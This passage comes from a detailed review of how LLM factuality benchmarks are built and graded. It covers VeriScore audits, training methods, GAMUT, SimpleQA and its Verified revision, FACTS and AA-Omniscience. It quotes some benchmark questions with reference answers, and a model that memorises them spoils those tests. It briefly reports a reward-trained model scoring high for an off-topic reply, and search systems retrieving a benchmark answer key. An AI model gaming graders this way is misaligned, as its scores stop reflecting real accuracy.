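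The two agreed on 78% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The search results did support the other 35%. Song and colleagues had shown that claims labeled "unsupported" are seldom false, and the audit shows that the label itself is often wrong.

If those rates held generally, a model's real share of supported claims would be

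0.97P + 0.35(1 − P) = 0.35 + 0.62P

where *P* is the share that VeriScore reports. A reported 60% would become about 72%, so the proportion of unsupported claims would fall from 40% to 28%. A reported 90% would barely change, at 91%. The gap between the two models would shrink from 30 points to 19. VeriScore would still rank them correctly, but it would exaggerate the difference.

These corrected figures are only illustrative. The 97% and 65% come from the 203 claims on which the annotators agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Unlike ordinary answers, the sample also had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, and true claims that no search result mentions would increase the error in the same direction.

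The source of evidence had a larger effect. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the original model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. The same difference in evidence complicated the comparison between SAFE and FActScore's annotators.

### Five training methods compared

The audit was part of a larger test of five methods for training models to be more factual. Each had reported gains, but with different models, data and graders. Amatya and colleagues applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and graded the results in the same way. These are the figures for biographies:

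| Version | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 |

None of the methods substantially improved results on biographies, a second set of long answers or two sets of short questions. FAITH has the highest precision in the table because training on short answers had taught the model to reply in a few words. FactGRPO made one small, statistically significant gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, but the gain was no longer significant when the team raised K from 20 to 23.

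The methods may still be useful, because the team trained each version only once, on a small model and often for less time than the original papers did. FactGRPO, for example, got about a tenth of its published training. But the comparison shows that a grader's settings can easily outweigh the effect being measured. On the second set of long answers, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when the team counted answers without any claims as zero and 0.781 when it left them out.

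FactGRPO also exposed a weakness that SAFE's relevance check was meant to prevent. Its training rewards a model for supported claims and gives little weight to whether they answer the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reply scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

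VeriScore would credit those sentences too, because it has no relevance check. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other long answers. These drops are probably too large, because the annotators in the audit agreed with only 55% of the removals. Song and colleagues had similarly found that SAFE threw out relevant claims.

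### Missing facts

A checker that starts from the claims in an answer cannot detect what the answer leaves out. Precision favours answers that say little, as FAITH's score shows. F1@K penalises short answers, but it counts every claim equally, however important. A biography of Marie Curie could omit both Nobel Prizes and still reach K claims with details of her schooling.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, try to measure completeness directly. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question, about a photograph of a plate of jollof rice, asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted a list of what a good answer should contain, and trained annotators revised the list over two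 rounds.

The lists average 15 checks and allow for questions with many good answers. For example, if seven dishes use an ingredient, one check may require any two of them, with extra credit for naming more. Other checks test whether the steps of a process come in the right order. Each check belongs to one of three levels of importance, which carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score.

A language model decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for each level is

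s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks met, partly met, missed and contradicted. Suppose an answer meets five checks out of ten and misses the other five. It scores 5/10, or 0.50. If it contradicts one of those five instead of missing it, the score drops to (5 − 2) / (5 + 4 + 2), or about 0.27. Admitting ignorance is therefore better than guessing wrong, but neither earns credit.

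Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer, 2.6%, but missed 38.6% and scored 53.1%. Every model left out far more than it got wrong, which precision alone would not show. Some omissions occurred because the model failed to recognise the object in the photograph. When the team named the object in the question, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%.

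GAMUT doesn't penalise false statements about matters outside its lists, so it can complement a claim-by-claim check but not replace one. The lists may also favour some models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them. Gemini was also the main judge. When the team had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade all the answers, the ranking and Gemini's score of 58.7% stayed the same, which is good evidence against bias in the judging. But Claude used the same lists, so this check doesn't rule out that they favour the facts Gemini tends to include.

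## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: short questions with one agreed answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer, that models answer closed-book. (This is a different team from the one behind LongFact.) One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. This format avoids most of the problems of automatically grading long answers, which requires separating the claims, deciding which ones matter, and interpreting searches that find nothing.

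The narrow format makes grading far easier but limits what can be inferred from a score. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that answers short questions correctly will also be accurate when it writes several paragraphs full of facts.

### Writing a question with one answer

OpenAI had people it calls AI trainers write the questions, and each question had to have one indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" broke this rule because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Writers also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

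The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. Writers could not add "as of 2023" instead, because the team thought this would make the questions contrived. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, and the writer had to link to a web page that supported the answer. ChatGPT checked the drafts for problems such as missing units, and faulty ones went back to the writers.

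A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The team dropped a question if ChatGPT judged that the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought the question had several answers or one that could change. Together, the two trainers supplied two to four source pages for each question, which had to come from at least two web domains.

This is a stronger check than the repeat labelling by Niwa and colleagues, because SimpleQA's second trainer had to find the answer from the question alone. Two people writing free-form answers will also rarely match by chance, so raw agreement is more informative than it is for true-or-false labels.

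### The third trainer

To estimate how many errors remained, the team had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. ChatGPT marked 94.4% of the answers as matching the reference. The researchers examined the other 56 themselves:

| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---:|
| ChatGPT rejected an answer that did match | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
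| The question or its reference had a real problem | 28 |

The paper's estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty comes from the 28 real problems. For a sample of this size, the 95% interval is about 2% to 4%. In some of these cases, informed people could reasonably give either answer, so the label is not strictly an error. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Other questions didn't specify whether a distance was by road or by air, or had two right answers, such as the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce.

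The check would miss a mistake that all three trainers copied from the same page, as well as any wrong answer that ChatGPT accepted as a match. The team ran it after removing questions on which the first two trainers disagreed, so the 94.4% measures agreement on the finished questions, not on questions of this kind in general. Wei and colleagues do not report how many questions they removed because of the second trainer's answers.

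### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

ChatGPT also grades the models' answers. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and assigns one of three grades. The paper illustrates the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, for which the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
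|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference and contradicts none of it | Weghorst, with the minutes in which he scored |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps Virgil van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Lacks part of the reference but contradicts none of it | I don't know |

The researchers read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. They did not study the grader formally, but the agreement is far better than anyone has reported for graders of long answers. Checking whether two names match is much easier than deciding whether ten search results support a sentence.

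To reduce the three grades to one number, the team used an F-score. It combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that attempts fewer questions and gets 80% of those right reaches the same F-score with only about 19% of all questions correct. The F-score therefore gives some credit for not answering questions the model would likely get wrong.

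But the F-score can also reward guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains, on average, by guessing when it is more than 50% confident. For most models, the break-even point is much lower. Suppose a model has one question left after c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, and let D = 2c + 2i + n. Leaving the last question unanswered gives a score of 2c / (D + 1). Answering it with a chance *q* of being right gives an expected score of 2(c + q) / (D + 2). Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever *q* is greater than c / (D + 1), which is half the score for leaving the question unanswered. If that score is 40%, the model gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

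Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, got 36.1% wrong and left 35.0% unanswered, for an F-score of 35.0. If it had guessed on all the unanswered questions and been right a fifth of the time, it would have added 7 correct answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 questions, and raised its F-score to 35.9.

Wei and colleagues describe an alternative without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an unanswered question 0, and a wrong answer −p. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than p / (1 + p), which is 50% if p = 1 and 90% if p = 9. The last two columns below show the paper's results under this rule, in points per 100 questions.

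| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | p = 1 | p = 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 | −171 |

GPT-4o drops from second to last under either penalty because it almost never declined to answer. At p = 9, Claude 3 Haiku comes first although it gave the fewest correct answers, and a program that refused every question would outscore all four. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use. AA-Omniscience, a later benchmark, builds a penalty for wrong answers into its main score, the Omniscience Index.

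The team also tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy. When they asked models to state a confidence with each answer, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the stated confidence was consistently too high. They then asked each question 100 times and recorded how often a model gave its most common answer. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly equaled the chance that the answer was right. This suggests that repeated sampling can be a better guide to a model's reliability than its stated confidence.

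### A narrow range of facts

The questions cover many subjects, but Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326, or roughly 80%. The next most common source was the fan encyclopedia site Fandom, with 410. The rule requiring two domains only partly protects against a mistake in Wikipedia, since the second site may have taken the fact from there. A high score is also weak evidence of how well a model handles subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, where Zhao and colleagues found that models do worse.

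The answers are also unevenly spread across types, with dates making up 32.8% and people's names 24.1%. A model that is unusually bad with dates would therefore lose a lot of marks for that one weakness.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that many of SimpleQA's questions are near-copies of one another. For example, 119 ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight ask for the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven ask in which *South Park* episode something happens. Haas and colleagues suspect that the trainers' incentives encouraged this, since a trainer who has found one obscure fact that a model gets wrong can easily write dozens more questions on the same pattern. The Colombian questions alone are worth 2.7 points, so a model whose training data happened to include a good list of these towns could overtake a rival without being more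 accurate on other subjects.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues, at Google, cut the set down to 1,000 questions and corrected many of the answers. They published the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage:

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
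| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' crawling choices | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts removed repetition. To find questions with similar meanings, the team used a Google model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then dropped questions whose lists were too similar. This removed most of the Colombian questions. To find similar wording, they used a measure that gives more weight to rare words and reviewed the close matches by hand. Removing 38% of the benchmark this way barely changed Gemini's score, so the repetition had little effect on it, though it could have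 affected other models' scores.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages or use them for training. Because many SimpleQA questions concern facts that only a few sites record, the team next removed every question whose source pages came from publishers that had set such controls for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This removed 809 questions, 30% of those left after the earlier cuts. The finished benchmark therefore tests few facts that appear mainly on sites closed to AI companies, and a model's score may not show how accurately it answers questions about them.

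The team then removed some questions with the most common answer types and topics. In the finished set, 22% of answers are dates, 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on its own runs of the benchmark.

To check the labels, Haas and colleagues compared the original source pages with the answers of several models that could search the web. For non-numeric answers, they dropped questions that were ambiguous or whose sources disagreed, and corrected the reference answer where they could. This removed 101 questions and raised Gemini's score by 2.1 points. Gemini answers almost every question, so its F-score is close to its accuracy, and the figures imply that it had been right on only about 30 of the 101. For numeric answers, they dropped another 44 questions whose sources differed from the reference answer by more than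 5%.

The smaller set gives less precise scores. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points with 1,000 questions and ±1.5 points with 4,326. The actual loss of precision is smaller, because the larger set includes 119 questions about Colombian towns, which provide far less information than 119 unrelated questions would.

### How close a number has to be

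The original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. With a reference of "120k", it accepted 115k and 124k but rejected 113k. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference was 8,282, so the grader accepted only that number and marked a model's answer of 8,333 wrong, although it was off by less than 1%.

Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the reference answer for each such question. Small counts still need an exact match. Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000, get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. For the UN Volunteers, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct.

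This change alone raised Gemini's score from 56.5 to 58.4, nearly as much as removing the 101 doubtful questions had, although the questions and the model stayed the same. The ranges make grading more consistent because the grader no longer has to interpret a vague rule, but people still choose how wide they are. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, but the range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a fairly loose guess would be accepted.

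The team also looked for responses that the grader scored inconsistently. They graded each response ten times, with a setting that made the grader's output more random, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some gave the right answer with extra information. Others included a remark that the fact was hard to find, or listed several candidates.

The new instructions require the grader to judge only the part of the response that answers the question, so true additions should no longer count against a model. They also change how the grader marks a list of guesses. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model might list "Malia and Sasha", "Malia and Jackie" and "Joey and Malia" without settling on one. The grader would mark this incorrect under the original instructions, but not attempted under the new ones. If the model does settle on an answer, the grader marks only that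 answer. The change was meant to stop models from gaining by listing possible answers, though an unanswered question lowers the F-score less than a wrong answer does.

### Google's interest in the result

Haas and colleagues work for Google, which makes Gemini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the 13 models they tested. They also did the filtering and corrections themselves. OpenAI likewise created SimpleQA and used it to compare its own models with Anthropic's.

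The published numbers give little sign that the revision favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro. It already led on the original questions, by 4.6 points over GPT-5, and the revision cut that lead to 3.3:

| Model | F-score | Change from original SimpleQA | Accuracy | Accuracy when attempted | Attempted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | +0.5 | 55.3% | 55.9% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | +1.8 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 94.6% |
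| o3 | 51.9 | +1.9 | 51.6% | 52.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | −3.5 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | −4.0 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | +2.9 | 23.0% | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | −4.4 | 12.5% | 36.9% | 33.9% |

When it gave an answer, Claude Opus 4 was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it attempted only about a third of the questions. Its low rank therefore reflects how often it declined to answer as much as how much it knew.

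The changes for GPT-4o, o4-mini and the two Claude models were statistically significant. The most likely reason for the drops is how the team chose which questions to keep.

### Adversarial selection

Both benchmarks use adversarial selection. SimpleQA's writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4, but the team later replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that some questions would be easier.

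SimpleQA scores do not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, first reported the low scores as a sign of the models' general ability, but later published a correction explaining that the questions had been chosen to be difficult for models.

The selection can also put the models used as filters at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Claude, which had played no part in the selection and did not score highly either. When choosing among similar questions, the SimpleQA Verified team preferred those that all three of its filter models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got wrong. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower than on the original set, and the two Claude models, which are successors to one of the filters, each scored about 4 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to another filter, scored only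 1.4 points lower.

Selecting for difficulty also favors questions with wrong reference answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, which makes the question look hard.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and a model knows the answers to 90% of the 1,000. It gets 97 of the 970 correctly labelled questions wrong. It is also marked wrong on the 30 mislabelled ones, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Keeping only the questions marked wrong leaves 127, including those 30, so the share with wrong labels rises from 3% to about 24%.

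Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, *c* the share of mislabelled items that survive the selection, *f* the share of all items that survive, and θ the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the example, θ = 0.03 × 1 / 0.127. The better the model used as a filter, the fewer items survive and the worse the problem gets. If the model knew only 40% of the answers, 612 questions would survive and about 5% of them would be mislabelled. Benchmark builders who select against today's much stronger models therefore need cleaner labels than OpenAI did in 2024.

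Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, after two other teams had relabelled it. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Images differ from factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to any test that treats failure as a sign of difficulty.

This effect can be used to find mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. An automatic check of flagged questions found that the reference was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. The similarity to the invented 24% above is a coincidence, since the audit used a different rule for picking questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026),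 a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong. Neither approach gives the error rate of a whole benchmark, because both select the questions where errors are most likely.

Checking reference answers after selecting questions for difficulty reduces the number of wrong answers that remain. In SimpleQA, a second trainer answered each question after it had passed the difficulty test, so a question that a wrong reference answer had helped to pass could still be removed. Haas and colleagues also made most of their difficulty-based choices before comparing sources. They then removed 145 of 1,218 questions for ambiguity or conflicting sources, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimated error rate. They may have concentrated the errors by favoring questions that three models had failed, but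 they may also have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's researchers.

A later check does not always solve the problem. ImageNet-Hard is a set of photographs that one model could not classify. Even after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, Guo found that 32% of the set's images from ImageNet had no correct label.

After cleaning the labels, Haas and colleagues dropped 73 more questions that all three filter models had answered correctly, to leave developers as much room for improvement as on the original set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. That is almost exactly what would happen if Gemini had also answered all 73 correctly, since about 627 right answers out of 1,073 would become 554 out of 1,000. Average scores on the two versions are nearly the same because the better labels made the test easier and dropping these questions made it harder again.

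This last cut came after the label check, so it can have raised the share of wrong labels only slightly. If 1% of the 1,073 questions still had wrong labels and the cut removed none of them, the share would rise to about 1.1%. Haas and colleagues did not publish an error estimate for the finished set, so the true share is unknown.

### Scores in 2026

Closed-book scores have risen sharply since the first tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified went from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists these scores on the same benchmark in June 2026:

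| Model | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning effort | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9% |

The test is meant to measure stored knowledge, but how long a model reasons also affects its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% in its weakest mode, almost 13 points lower than at maximum effort.

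Scores also depend on how willing a model is to answer. When Epoch AI asked the questions with no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added a note to the prompt saying that there is no penalty for a wrong guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score. These choices make the result a cleaner measure of what a model knows, but it no longer measures whether a model can tell when it doesn't know, which is what Wei and colleagues set out to test.

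Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published results, listed ERNIE 5.0 first on the original SimpleQA in February 2026 with 74.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 69.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 54%. LLM Stats, a similar site, puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first with 97.1%. The two lists almost certainly mix different test conditions. Wizwand lists another version of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 28.0%, and a 69-point gap between such similar models makes sense only if one of them could search the web. Haas and colleagues found that tools also bring scores on SimpleQA Verified close to perfect.

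Label errors do not yet limit closed-book scores. Even if 3% of the labels in SimpleQA Verified were wrong, they would account for only 3 of the 24 points that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost. The rest would come from facts that the model had not learned or failed to reproduce. But as models improve, wrong labels make up a larger share of the measured errors. At a score of 90%, the same 3% would account for almost a third of them, and small differences between the best models would mean little.

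Scores with search have already reached that limit on the original set. A score of 97.1% leaves 2.9% of answers marked wrong, which is about the share of questions OpenAI estimates are faulty, so the remaining errors may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than in the model. A much higher score would be suspicious, because a model can match a wrong reference answer only by luck, by finding the same mistaken page or by finding the answer key.

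Some systems that search the web find SimpleQA's answers during testing. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search systems from the company Perplexity. For about 1% of SimpleQA questions, the systems retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. Two of the three got every one of those questions right, scoring about 7 points higher than on the other questions. That advantage would raise their overall scores by less than a tenth of a point, but other sites may also carry the answers. When the researchers allowed only pages from before SimpleQA's release, scores fell.

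A closed-book model can't look up the answers during the test, but it may have seen them in training. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. SimpleQA's answers have been public since 2024, and SimpleQA Verified reuses its questions, so cleaning the labels did not remove this risk.

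## FACTS and AA-Omniscience: whether rankings carry over between benchmarks

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 13 models on SimpleQA Verified. Two leaderboards from late 2025 help show whether it also leads on other facts, with a search engine, or over a longer conversation. Google's FACTS suite runs the same 15 models through four tests. AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers professional subjects and subtracts points for wrong answers.

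### Building FACTS Parametric

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions that models answer closed-book. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that had interested many users, then chose the least common topics among them because popular topics tend to be easy. The questions often read like search queries, such as "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (the answer is Tommy Morgan).

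A language model removed questions that lacked a single short, stable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, then gave each remaining question a provisional answer, and the team kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. Next, five open-weight models tried the questions without search, and the team kept only the questions that all five got wrong, judged against Gemini's answer.

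Three people then independently checked each surviving question. They saw the provisional answer and a link, but were told to judge from the web as a whole. If they couldn't find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact, the question was rejected. They counted disputed facts as inaccurate. An annotator could propose a small correction to fix a question, and a new annotator decided whether to accept it.

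The test required Wikipedia as a source because developers are widely assumed to train models on it, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall something it had probably seen. The rule also means that the test, like SimpleQA, measures little of what models know about facts missing from Wikipedia.

The checks missed at least one question whose answer could change. The published question asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record without giving a date, so the reference answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws would become wrong if he fought again.

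### Gemini's part in the test

Cheng and colleagues filtered with five open-weight models to avoid putting any tested model at a disadvantage, as probably happened to GPT-4o on SimpleQA Verified. All 15 models in their main results are commercial. The paper does not name the five open-weight models, so readers can't tell whether any is closely related to a model on the leaderboard.

Gemini's role in selecting the questions is harder to dismiss as a source of bias. A question could enter the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, found an answer that Wikipedia supported. If that answer was wrong, the five filter models would probably all fail to match it, and the question would look hard. Human annotators should have removed most such cases, but they saw Gemini's answer before judging it, whereas SimpleQA's second trainer had to find an answer from the question alone. Any mistake the annotators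 missed could favour Gemini models, which may make the same mistake from memory.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers. It uses SimpleQA's three grades plus "unknown", for cases where it can't tell whether an answer matches the reference, and the team averages three gradings of each answer. To test for bias, Cheng and colleagues compared these results with those of a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and report that the models' ranking stayed the same. This is reassuring about the grading, but it doesn't show whether Gemini's part in choosing the questions and drafting the answers helped Google's models.

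### Building FACTS Search

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. People wrote 328 of them, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. One question asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan status to a drug identified only by its database number. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences in scores do not come from using different search engines.

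The largest group has 932 questions, each of which replaces a name with a description. The paper's example turns "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Ono married three times, so the new question has more than one correct answer. To catch problems like this, three raters checked that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years, and the team kept only the questions that all three raters approved.

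Here, using Gemini to select questions put Google's models at a disadvantage. For about a third of the questions, the builders required that a Gemini model had failed even with search. They also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

### Fifteen models on two tests

These are the scores and ranks of the 15 models, with the squared difference between each model's two ranks:

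| Model | Parametric | Rank | Search | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1 | 83.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 2 | 63.9% | 13 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 3 | 75.3% | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 57.1% | 4 | 74.8% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 5 | 77.7% | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 6 | 64.6% | 12 | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 7 | 62.4% | 14 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2% | 8 | 65.0% | 11 | 9 |
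| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 9 | 60.0% | 15 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 10 | 73.2% | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 11 | 74.5% | 5 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 12 | 66.2% | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4% | 13 | 66.3% | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 14 | 67.9% | 7 | 49 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 15 | 67.3% | 8 | 49 |

Cheng and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two columns, but the published scores are enough to calculate one. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 430, so for *n* = 15 models

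ρ = 1 − 6 × 430 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 2,580 / 3,360 ≈ 0.23

A model's rank from memory is therefore a weak predictor of its rank with search. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 models, many from the same families. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7.

The two tests measure different abilities by design, so a low correlation between them does not mean that either is bad. FACTS Parametric rewards a large store of remembered facts. In FACTS Search, a model can look up what it does not know, but it has to split the question into steps, write good queries and combine the results. GPT-5 mini answered 67.9% of questions correctly on Search but 16.0% on Parametric, partly because it declined to answer two-thirds of the Parametric questions.

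How the team chose the questions probably contributed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second to thirteenth on a test that its builders had partly filtered against Gemini models. Leaving out the two Gemini 2.5 models raises the correlation to about 0.47. Search scores for seven models also lie within four points of one another, with margins of error of about two points each, so the exact order of those models means little.

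The main leaderboard averages these two tests with two others, one on answering questions about images and one on staying faithful to a supplied document. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same average, 50.5 and 50.4, although GPT-4.1 answered 51.5% of the Parametric questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 30.7%.

Rankings carry over better when the tasks are alike. Haas and colleagues also report results for five of the models on SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test of short questions. The order by accuracy is the same on both tests: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. However, the last two are only 0.1 points apart on FACTS Parametric. The tests are also not fully independent, since both come from Google and Haas helped to lead both projects.

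### AA-Omniscience: questions written by a model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It is meant to test knowledge that people use at work, rather than trivia. An automated system built on GPT-5 drafted the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then filtered and revised them.

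For example, the system changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because many cases would fit the original question. It discarded a question about when the Python documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on a detail of the source page. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the team also tested them on models from several companies.

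Writing questions automatically makes it easy to add new topics, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing might suit models from the same family. They mention human review but don't report how often reviewers agreed or how many reference answers were wrong, whereas SimpleQA's builders published an estimate of their benchmark's error rate.

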